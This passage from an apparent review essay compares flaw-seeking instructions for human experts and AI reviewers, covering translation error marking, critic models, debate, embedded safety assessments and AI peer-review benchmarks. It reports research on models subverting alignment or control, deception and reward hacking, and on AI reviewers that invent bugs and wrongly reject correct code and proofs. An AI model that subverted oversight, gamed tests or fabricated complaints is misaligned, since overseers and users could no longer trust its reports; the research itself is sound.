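If the translators' marks were exactly right after they reviewed their own work, their first pass had found about 75% of the errors in Chinese-to-English translations and 69% in English-to-German. These estimates are probably too high, since a third pass might well find more errors. The deletions suggest that the translators later judged about one in ten of their original marks to be false alarms.

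There is some evidence that the added marks were not just unnecessary complaints. Riley and colleagues checked how often separate translators agreed on which of two translations was better, or on whether they were equally good. For English to German, agreement rose from 57% after one pass to about 65% when both sets of marks had received a second pass. For Chinese to English, it rose from 53% to about 57%. Random complaints would be unlikely to increase agreement.

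However, reviewers who see earlier marks sometimes keep false ones. The researchers inserted false marks for major errors into one document in each language pair. On average, translators deleted most of them but left 13% unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. One translator left 79% unchanged. Experts who receive an ordinary rater's marks may therefore keep some of that rater's false marks in the reference labels.

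Showing two translations together also reveals missed errors. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time and in two side by side. If two translations share the same wrong words, a consistent rater should mark the error in both. Translators who saw one translation at a time did this for only 27% of such errors in Chinese to English and 45% in English to German, compared with 68% and 79% when they saw both together.

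The same expert judged the same words inconsistently under the same instruction to mark errors. This is a serious problem for reference labels because one model's output can fail while another's passes with an identical mistake.

The side-by-side format also led translators to notice different errors. Song and colleagues reviewed 50 Chinese-to-English passages and found that many of the accuracy errors marked side by side were unmarked in the one-at-a-time version, though they do not give a count. The average number of marks per translator fell from 2,936 one at a time to 2,642 side by side for Chinese to English, and changed little for English to German (900 and 946). The format apparently changed where translators looked rather than simply making them readier to mark errors. However, the researchers had collected the one-at-a-time marks a year earlier, and the translators' habits could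 have changed since then.

The same translators also compared pairs of translations side by side without marking errors, choosing the better one or calling them about the same. This is one of the closest available comparisons of error marking with holistic judgment, because the raters, translations and side-by-side display were the same. The same system came out ahead under both methods in nine of ten system pairs, and in the tenth the holistic method showed no clear difference. Translators agreed with one another somewhat more when they marked errors, especially for English to German. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing without marking costs about a third less than ordinary MQM. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better might reasonably use the cheaper method, but it doesn't establish whether either model's output is acceptable.

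### Experts checking an AI judge's scores

None of the translation studies has a known set of errors, so they cannot give true hit and false-alarm rates. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in a different expert task. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and explanations, rated how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own.

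The researchers replaced some of the AI judge's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points away from the original on a five-point scale. After screening out unsuitable cases, they analyzed 26 of these wrong scores. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and told them to "verify, don't copy", but did not mention the planted errors. An error counted as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the wrong score 1 or 2 out of 5.

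The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and gave false alarms on 10% of the correct scores, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. These figures are almost the same as those for the hypothetical holistic reviewers in the worked example, even though the experts were directly instructed to verify. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of the subtler ones that were off by two.

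The experts revised their scores in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the cases with a correct AI score. They had already scored the videos without help, so keeping their original score was often the right response to a wrong suggestion. The low revision rate therefore doesn't mean they ignored the errors they noticed.

The study had no group with a different instruction, so it cannot show whether "verify, don't copy" helped. A single researcher also decided which scores were correct after seeing the AI judge's comments, which could have biased those decisions in the judge's favor. Checking whether a score is fair is also more subjective than checking whether a program works.

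Experts can miss a factual error when they lack the relevant knowledge. One video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly said that DNA is copied during an early stage of the division, when it is copied beforehand. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI judge identified the mistake.

### Raters who distrust AI

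Raters also bring their own attitudes to a task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The crowdworkers believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and included deliberate errors. A week earlier, 1,230 of the crowdworkers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation.

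People who were more skeptical of AI missed fewer errors but also changed more figures that were already right, which is the pattern a lower threshold for flagging errors would produce. The skeptics were also more accurate overall, but four of the seven figures used to measure accuracy were wrong, which favors people who flag readily.

As in the Dutch study of auditors, skepticism here was an existing attitude, not the result of an instruction. The researchers tried to influence participants' expectations by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, but this had no meaningful effect on later answers.

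The effort needed to report an error did affect how many corrections participants made. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter it missed more errors but made fewer needless corrections. The extra work apparently raised their criterion for calling a figure wrong. Expert graders who must explain every complaint could respond the same way, even if they are told to look for flaws.

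Participants' knowledge also affected how well they did. They corrected 82% of figures with a typing error, but only 31% of those that broke one of the task's rules about which emissions to count. One figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing how companies report emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Experts in emissions reporting would probably do much better on such cases, and the researchers warn that experts' motivation and biases may also differ from crowdworkers'.

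### Separating the instruction from the format

An experiment that replaces an overall score with MQM changes the instruction and also requires the rater to locate and classify each error. This extra work could raise the rater's criterion for marking an error, as it did when crowdworkers had to enter the correct figure, but it could also make the rater read more closely. If the rater then catches more errors, the researcher cannot tell whether the cause was the instruction, the closer reading or the extra time.

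MQM also shifts the decision about how errors add up to overall quality from raters to researchers. A passage with five minor errors gets the same score as one with a single serious mistranslation, though a rater may consider the first perfectly usable. To turn MQM marks into accept-or-reject labels, a developer has to choose a cut-off. Rejecting passages with any mark would produce far more false alarms than rejecting only those with a major error. The cut-off could also change how much the two groups of raters in the English-to-Russian study appear to differ, since the professionals and in-house raters marked almost equal numbers of major errors but very different numbers of minor ones.

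Comparisons between whole protocols can still help a developer choose one. The translation results suggest that developers should pay for qualified raters before adopting a more elaborate form, and should not treat one expert's single pass as a complete list of errors. But these comparisons can't show how much an expert's verdicts would change if only the wording of the instruction changed. Measuring that requires giving comparable experts the same outputs, answer form, time and scoring rule, much as the randomized code-review experiment did when it added a short security instruction to an otherwise identical task. Showing raters a written critique is a different kind of change, because it gives them a possible error to check instead of telling them to find one.

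## Assigned critics and opposing arguments in AI evaluation

A reviewer told to look for flaws both searches for errors and gives the verdict. Developers can instead split these tasks, so that one person or model argues that an output is flawed and a separate judge decides whether the complaint is right. The critic can then report weak suspicions, because the judge will check them. But the judge has to distinguish real problems from invented ones, and may not take a complaint seriously if the critic was obliged to make it.

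### Sincere and assigned dissent

A devil's advocate is a group member asked to argue against the group's preferred view, whatever they believe. Groups use the role to avoid agreeing too early. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether it works as well as sincere disagreement.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments attributed to other people, which the researchers had written in advance. Each participant favored a low award and learned that two others agreed. For some participants, a fourth person, B, also agreed. For the rest, B argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments for a high award were the same whether sincere or assigned, so any difference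 in thinking between those two groups of participants had to come from their beliefs about why B was making them.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that the devil's advocate in their earlier work mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Participants in that study didn't know what the advocate believed. In a new experiment, the researchers varied whether participants knew this and whether the advocate's real opinion matched the assigned one. They measured the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed. Sincere dissent produced better results than all three versions of the devil's advocate.

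People may discount an objection if they think the critic would have made one anyway. This is partly reasonable, because when a critic has to object to every output, the existence of an objection is no evidence of a flaw. But the judge should still consider the objection's content, since a program that lets users open "/safedir_private" is unsafe regardless of why the critic checked.

These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, so they can't show whether dissent made verdicts more accurate. The critic's sincerity may also matter less to an expert who can test a complaint by running a program than to someone deciding on a fair award, who has no comparable test.

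An assigned critic may be more useful when real disagreement already exists. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives, then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed. In some groups, one member played devil's advocate. Over several decisions, groups with both initial disagreement and a devil's advocate became less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option. The role may have helped members express doubts they already had. On a panel of expert graders, an assigned critic might similarly help a grader who has noticed something odd but hesitates to raise it.

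### Reading arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues tested a written version of this idea in the first study of *Confirmation bias*. They asked 192 people, recruited online, four questions each. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants made an initial guess, questioned a chatbot without using the internet, and then gave a final answer with a probability. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers put them to it directly beforehand. All participants knew it was usually right.

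Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They were told that at least one of the arguments must contain a problem, such as bad logic or a made-up fact. Because this amounts to a mild flaw-seeking instruction, the study cannot separate its effect from that of the opposing arguments.

Participants who read the arguments answered 73% of the questions correctly, against 69% for those who did not, but the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 75%. The arguments did significantly improve accuracy on questions where the model was wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

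Across both groups, participants gave the right answer in 72 (37.5%) of the 192 cases where the model was wrong. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. If rejecting a wrong model answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, d′ and the criterion were both about 0.6. Participants were therefore poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and reluctant to disagree with the model.

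A gain on wrong answers has little effect on overall accuracy because only a quarter of the model's answers were wrong. If the arguments made no difference when the model was right, the four-point difference in overall accuracy would require a gain of about 16 points when it was wrong, roughly from 30% to 46%. A loss of just over five points on the right answers would cancel the effect of that gain on overall accuracy.

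The strong statistical result for wrong answers suggests that the real gain was larger than 16 points and came with a small loss on right answers, although Recchia and colleagues found no clear trade-off of this kind. The estimate of overall accuracy is also imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from a 2-point loss to a 10-point gain, so the study doesn't rule out a useful overall benefit.

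The arguments seem to have made participants more cautious about the model in general. After the conversation, participants who had read the arguments raised the odds they gave to the model's original answer about threefold on average, compared with about fivefold for those who had not. This difference did not depend significantly on whether the model was right. A general loss of trust can still improve accuracy on wrong answers, because participants trusted those answers less to begin with and a small further loss could change their verdict. Most participants still favored the model's answer when it was right, but with less confidence.

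The same caution made participants' probabilities less accurate. The group with opposing arguments had a Brier score of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the group without them. Lower scores are better, and the measure penalizes misplaced confidence. Opposing arguments might therefore help a developer who wants a plain verdict on each output, but might not help one who uses the graders' stated confidence.

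In 40 of the 72 correct answers, participants drew out contradictions from the chatbot or pieced the answer together from what it told them. The other 32 did not come from catching the model in an error. In 20 of these, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation, despite having given the wrong one earlier. In the other 12, the participant already knew the answer, broke the rules, apparently selected an option they did not intend, or learned nothing useful. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work less well against a model whose mistaken claims are consistent with one another.

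### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

The second study gave participants more time and access to outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. Participants gave an initial answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

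Half of the participants also received six research questions, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For example, one question about a Lojban translation was about the exact meaning of a word the answer depended on. This is like giving a reviewer a list of possible weak points, but the list came from the model that might have made the mistake.

The research questions did not help. Participants who received them answered 73% correctly, compared with 74% for those who did not. Among the first 67 participants, those with the research questions did significantly worse (72% compared with 74%). Among the 39 recruited later, who earned an extra $15 for most correct answers, the difference was not significant.

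In both groups, research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. The research questions made people more hesitant about the model's right answers but no more skeptical of its wrong ones, so they did not help people tell the two apart.

Judging by their explanations, many participants became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the model. Recchia and colleagues quote one who wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Failing to find an error is good evidence that an answer is right only if the search would probably have found an error in a wrong one. Suppose 20 minutes of research would turn up contrary evidence for 20% of wrong answers and, misleadingly, for 5% of right ones. A participant who was 75% confident in the model's answer and found no contrary evidence should then be only 78% confident.

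For the 12 problems the model got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the research questions likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer. Even among the questions the model had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. A critic that gives reviewers mostly unhelpful leads can use up time they would have spent on better ones.

Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have pulled both strong and weak researchers toward the model's accuracy of 75%. This needs testing because the comparison group had only ten people, but it gives developers a reason to consider having experts work out an answer before they see the model's.

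Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be less vulnerable to this bias because they find the answers easier to evaluate. The researchers also reanalyzed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6). Participants may have answered from their own knowledge when they could and trusted the chatbot otherwise. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, so the comparison doesn't show that questioning the chatbot did harm.

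In a related method called debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. In several experiments, judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time. That adviser is easier to outperform than a real model, which usually chooses the right answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test, when they published, in which such a method with human judges had outperformed a modern frontier model that chose its own answer.

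### Models that write critiques

Unlike a pair of opposing arguments, a critique presents only the case against an output. In early experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2022), models wrote critiques of summaries, pointing out inaccuracies and missing information. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working without them. That figure doesn't measure how often a critique persuaded people to condemn a sound summary.

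McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but its longer critiques also contained more invented bugs. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, which is the benefit a separate judge is supposed to provide.

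The size of that benefit depends on how the judge treats real and false complaints. If the judge considers only outputs that the critic has flagged, then

final hit rate = critic's hit rate × share of real complaints upheld

final false-alarm rate = critic's false-alarm rate × share of false complaints upheld

Suppose an eager critic flags 90% of flawed outputs, correctly naming the flaw each time, and 40% of sound ones. The table shows the results with two different judges when this critic reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed.

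| | Critic alone | With a discerning judge | With a deferential judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real complaints upheld | all | 80% | 90% |
| False complaints upheld | all | 25% | 56% |
| Flawed outputs rejected, of 100 | 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Sound outputs rejected, of 900 | 360 | 90 | 202 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 20% | 44% | 29% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.86 | 1.64 |

The discerning judge rejects 72 flawed outputs and 90 sound ones. In the earlier worked example, the holistic reviewers also rejected 90 sound outputs but caught only 45 flawed ones. The deferential judge catches more flawed outputs but rejects more than twice as many sound ones.

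The two rates at which false complaints were upheld match results from the previous section. In Riley and colleagues' study, translators kept 25% of planted false marks in one language pair, and in Dong and colleagues' study, teaching experts missed 56% of planted wrong scores. The two tasks are too different to show which figure is more typical, but developers shouldn't assume that an expert will filter out a critic's mistakes.

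The judge can also miss flaws that the critic overlooked, especially if the critique makes the rest of the output seem safe. An expert who reads the whole output independently could catch some of these flaws, but this would take more time and could add false alarms. Having the expert record a verdict before reading the critique would show which errors the expert and the critic each found.

A judge can also reject a flawed output for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* partly to detect this. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, and contain long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with specific errors. Researchers can therefore count a hit only when the judge identifies the real error, and can count false alarms on the correct solutions. Using the datasets to compare people who see critiques with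 people who don't would show how critiques affect both hits and false alarms, which the 50% figure does not establish.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Some outside organizations now act as critics of whole AI systems and of the companies' own safety tests. The evaluation group METR worked with several developers on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the developers used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies approved which private information it could disclose.

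In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which four organizations examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Two have published fairly specific mandates. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. They will ask whether training encourages such behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning about it would be detectable.

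Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce staff will examine how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Unlike Apollo Research, which looks for a named class of flaw in the models, Transluce looks for gaps in the tests meant to find flaws.

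Both mandates direct attention to particular problems without presuming that they exist. Apollo Research had earlier proposed a similarly balanced approach in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), where assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This is closer to the neutral starting point in auditing standards than to the role of a devil's advocate, who must argue one side.

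What assessors can see will also affect how much they find. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

A mandate describes what assessors will look for, not how often they succeed in finding it. If assessors find no serious gap in a six-week review, the tests may be sound or the assessors may have missed a problem. Developers could estimate the chance of a miss by giving assessors some models trained to hide a known behavior. They would also need to include models without that behavior to estimate how often assessors report a problem that isn't there.

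## Prompt experiments on AI reviewers

An expert who has already graded an output can't grade it afresh under a different instruction, so a human study needs separate groups of experts, and enough of them to average out individual differences. An AI model starts each review with no memory of the last one, so researchers can give it the same output under two instructions, change nothing else, and repeat the comparison thousands of times. This makes it fairly inexpensive to measure how often the reviewer catches real flaws and how often it reports false ones, though the results may apply only to the model tested.

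### Asking for cross-checks

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Some made a number in the abstract contradict the results, while others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers with an ordinary review prompt and with one that also told them to cross-check claims, for example by comparing the abstract's numbers with the tables. An error counted as detected only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong.

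The added instruction raised the error detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. Both models improved, whether or not they could see the figures, but still missed nearly four in five errors.

Alharbi tested the cross-checking prompt only on papers with planted errors, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The rate could be high, because half of the text-only reviews described figures the models had never received, and a model that invents a figure could also invent a mismatch between a figure and the text.

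In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and included clean papers. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. One prompt only asked for a referee report, which is close to a holistic instruction. The other, 978 lines long, explained how to check a paper's mathematics, numbers, citations and internal consistency. The table gives the share of planted errors each reviewer found.

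| | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

Claude Code is a coding agent that ran Claude Opus 4.7 with access to files, programming tools and an online archive of papers. In the astrophysics reviews, with the short prompt, it only read the paper and replied. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the papers' claims. Much of its gain therefore probably came from doing more work, not just from criticizing more readily.

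The false alarms are harder to interpret because Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of flags on clean papers that were clearly false, not the share of sound papers that a reviewer flags. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the short prompt, 12 of them false, and 69 with the long prompt, 9 of them false. The false share rose from 9% to 13% even though the number of false flags fell. GPT-5.5 also found more planted errors in that field with the long prompt, so it seems to have become better at distinguishing real problems from false ones.

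The share of false flags rose, however, from 1.0% to 5.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 on astrophysics papers, and it rose for all three standalone models on machine-learning papers. It fell for Claude Code in both fields. Across the leading systems, 30% of flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics papers and 67% were false in machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. An instruction that names mathematical errors could therefore produce more false alarms than one that names inconsistencies.

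The long prompt included both an instruction to look for errors and directions for checking for them, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the gains, because GPT-5.5 did about as well with a shorter version (68.9% on astrophysics and 76.1% on machine learning). AI models judged which errors the reviewers had found, and they also judged most of the flags on clean papers. A person checked the detection results for only one paper.

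Even a detailed instruction may not get a reviewer to consult a source. Claude Code could download cited papers but never did so in the astrophysics reviews, and it found only 26.7% of the planted citation errors. Skepthical, which the same researchers built, always retrieves cited papers and found 46.7%. The journal reviewers who received a study's registration but did no better at reducing discrepancies may also have failed to consult it. On the machine-learning papers, retrieval gave Skepthical no advantage, possibly because the models' training data already covered that literature well.

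The system in *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) writes a general review, looks for errors in a separate step, and then revises the review using what it found. It was stricter than other automated reviewers and better at distinguishing between papers. Experts could likewise record an overall verdict before looking for errors, which would show how much the search changed their minds.

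### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models reject correct code and accept buggy code. For each of more than 700 programming tasks, the models judged whether a correct program and a buggy one met the written requirement, without running either.

The simplest prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for a brief explanation, and a third asked for a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows the results for HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks. Jin and Chen call rejecting correct code a false negative, which is a false alarm in the terms used here.

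| | Correct programs rejected: verdict only / with explanation / with fix | Buggy programs accepted: verdict only / with explanation / with fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 58.5% / 73.2% | 2.4% / 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 34.1% / 36.0% | 2.4% / 1.2% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 23.2% / 34.1% | 8.5% / 7.3% / 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 86.6% / 84.1% | 17.1% / 6.7% / 6.1% |
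| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 31.1% / 48.8% | 6.7% / 14.6% / 4.9% |

For GPT-4o, the fullest prompt caught the last four buggy programs but raised the number of wrongly rejected programs from 43 to 120, or about 19 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught. GPT-4o became much more likely to reject programs and, if anything, slightly worse at telling good ones from bad. With a standard correction for perfect hit rates, d′ is about 2.6 for the verdict alone, 2.5 with an explanation and 2.1 with a fix, while the criterion falls from about −0.6 to −1.7.

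The same wording affected other models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed in the same direction as GPT-4o, but by much less. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash for an explanation slightly reduced both kinds of mistake on HumanEval. The same request made Mistral Small more lenient, so it accepted more buggy programs and rejected fewer correct ones. Asking for a fix then made it stricter than it was at the start.

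All the prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the models didn't write out their reasoning before deciding. The request itself seems to have shifted the verdict, possibly because asking for a fix suggests there is something to fix, much as a quota of criticisms suggests there are enough flaws to fill it.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48% of cases, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example that anyone could test. In another 14% it added a requirement that the task did not contain, in 13% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as using "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", and in 12% it misread the requirement. Models rarely complained about style or speed. Because the invented problems sound serious, a developer can't remove this kind of false alarm by telling the reviewer to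 ignore trivial problems.

Jin and Chen propose using the model's own fix to check its complaint. They run the original and corrected programs through tests, which can show whether the fix was needed. Expert graders could provide similar evidence by giving an input that makes the program fail.

These prompts changed what the models had to produce, but none told them to be suspicious or to assume that the code had a bug. Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, tried a much harsher prompt on 400 conference papers, asking three models to recommend rejection and assign a low score. Scores generally fell. But the prompt dictated the verdict instead of asking the models to look for flaws, and the researchers measured scores, not errors found. The result shows that the models followed an order to be negative, but it is little evidence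 of whether a skeptical attitude helps them find flaws.

Both studies used models released before 2026, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 from 2024 in the code experiment, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current models. But the differences between models have persisted. In the newer experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues, the long prompt raised detection on astrophysics papers by 25 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by less than one point for GPT-5.5.

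### Rejecting a proof if any check finds a flaw

Developers can also make an AI reviewer stricter by changing how they combine its verdicts. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) have a model check a mathematical proof several times and reject it if any check finds a serious error.

To see why this can work, suppose each check has probability h of flagging a flawed proof and probability f of flagging a sound one. If n checks are independent, then

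H = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A single check might catch a subtle error 30% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. If one flag from any of seven independent checks were enough to reject a proof, they would catch the error 92% of the time and wrongly reject 13% of sound proofs, raising d′ from about 1.5 to 2.5. A majority vote among the seven would catch the error only 13% of the time, because most of the checks would miss it. Huang and colleagues likewise found that majority voting hardly helped.

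They tested three versions of the method. The simplest repeats the same check of the whole proof. Another divides the proof into short passages and checks each one in the context of the full proof. The progressive version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, dropping a proof once a check finds a serious error. With the main results' settings, each proof receives at most seven checks.

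On 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, the progressive version raised GPT-5-mini's hit rate from about 66% to 82% and its false-alarm rate from 8% to 15%. The 66% is calculated from the published combined score. These rates correspond to a small rise in d′, from about 1.8 to 1.9, and a fall in the criterion from about 0.5 to 0.1. Seven independent checks, each as accurate as the first, would have caught nearly every flawed proof and rejected 45% of the sound ones. The actual changes were much smaller, which suggests that the checks tended to repeat one another's results.

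The model had instructions to accept proofs with only minor, easily fixable problems, so the extra strictness came mainly from letting any one check reject a proof. The later checks also focused the model on a particular passage, which was more efficient than rereading everything. In a smaller comparison using GPT-5-mini, the progressive method performed almost as well as twelve checks of the whole proof, and cost about 1.4 cents per proof instead of 7.1 cents.

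In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule with a model they had trained on expert annotations. Requiring all eight checks to accept a proof raised the hit rate from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 18.6% to 20.6%. The higher hit rate is worth the extra false alarms, but the test included just 94 proofs.

Combining different reviewers may help more than repeating one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information, so reviewers may need to be told specifically to look for missing information. Litvak didn't measure false positives, and any in the individual reviews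 would also appear in the combined set.

### Apparent false alarms that were real errors

If an annotator overlooked an error, a reviewer who finds it is wrongly recorded as raising a false alarm. Huang and colleagues therefore examined a sample of proofs that the annotators had marked correct but the progressive method had rejected.

| | Rejections examined | Groundless complaint | Minor problem | Real critical error |
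|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Most of Gemini 3 Pro's complaints were correct, and the annotators had missed serious errors. Almost all complaints from Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, were groundless. A reviewer that is better than the annotators could therefore have the same false-alarm rate as one that invents problems.

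The corrections can be large. If half of GPT-5-mini's apparent false alarms are real critical errors, as in this sample, its false-alarm rate falls from 15% to about 8%. But the samples are small, and the researchers were checking cases that counted against their own method. They did not look for errors in proofs that both the annotators and the model had accepted, which would lower the estimated hit rate if found.

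Kong and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about GPT-5.5. At its highest reasoning setting, the model rejected 95 proofs that experts had judged valid, and the researchers attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. It often treated conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. However, the researchers had no category for rejections where the experts had missed an error. The two studies also used different proofs, so their labels may have differed in quality.

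Scientific papers present the same difficulty. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduces a benchmark of real errors that authors acknowledged or that led to retractions. Because the same papers may contain other errors, it recommends a second expert review of what the models flag. A study that plants errors in papers has the same problem unless the original papers had no errors.

This could distort a comparison of instructions for human experts. Suppose the reference labels come from experts who judged overall quality and missed some subtle errors. When reviewers with a flaw-seeking instruction found those errors, their finds would count as false alarms, and the instruction would look worse than it is. A human study therefore needs a way to check disputed flags that doesn't favor either instruction.

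### Scores that penalize invented errors

Some benchmarks now penalize models for reporting errors that don't exist. In *SciReview*, experts insert a few plausible conceptual errors into research texts, and models try to find them. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, but its score fell to 10% when a single false positive disqualified the attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under this rule, and experts rated its reviews highest overall.

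This rule is severe because a few mistakes can ruin many reviews. If each complaint has an independent 10% chance of being false, a review with five complaints has a 41% chance of containing at least one false one. The rule would best suit a system that acts on every complaint automatically.

Other scores can hide a difference in criterion. Kong and colleagues asked models to judge 888 AI-written proofs that experts had assessed. They ranked the models by a balanced score that combines the shares of flawed proofs rejected and sound proofs accepted. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from their published rates.

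| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 73.3% | 21.1% | 76.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 74.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 64.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 54.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

GPT-5.5 has a far higher balanced score than Claude Opus 4.8, but their d′ values are almost the same. They differ mainly in that GPT-5.5 has a lower criterion for rejecting proofs. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, an instruction that made Claude Opus 4.8 readier to reject would remove most of the gap in balanced score. A developer comparing instructions could therefore see a better balanced score and wrongly conclude that reviewers had become better at telling sound outputs from flawed ones.

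A model can reject a flawed proof without finding the flaw. When Kong and colleagues also required the explanation to agree with the experts' analysis, GPT-5.5's hit rate fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation.

### From AI reviewers to human experts

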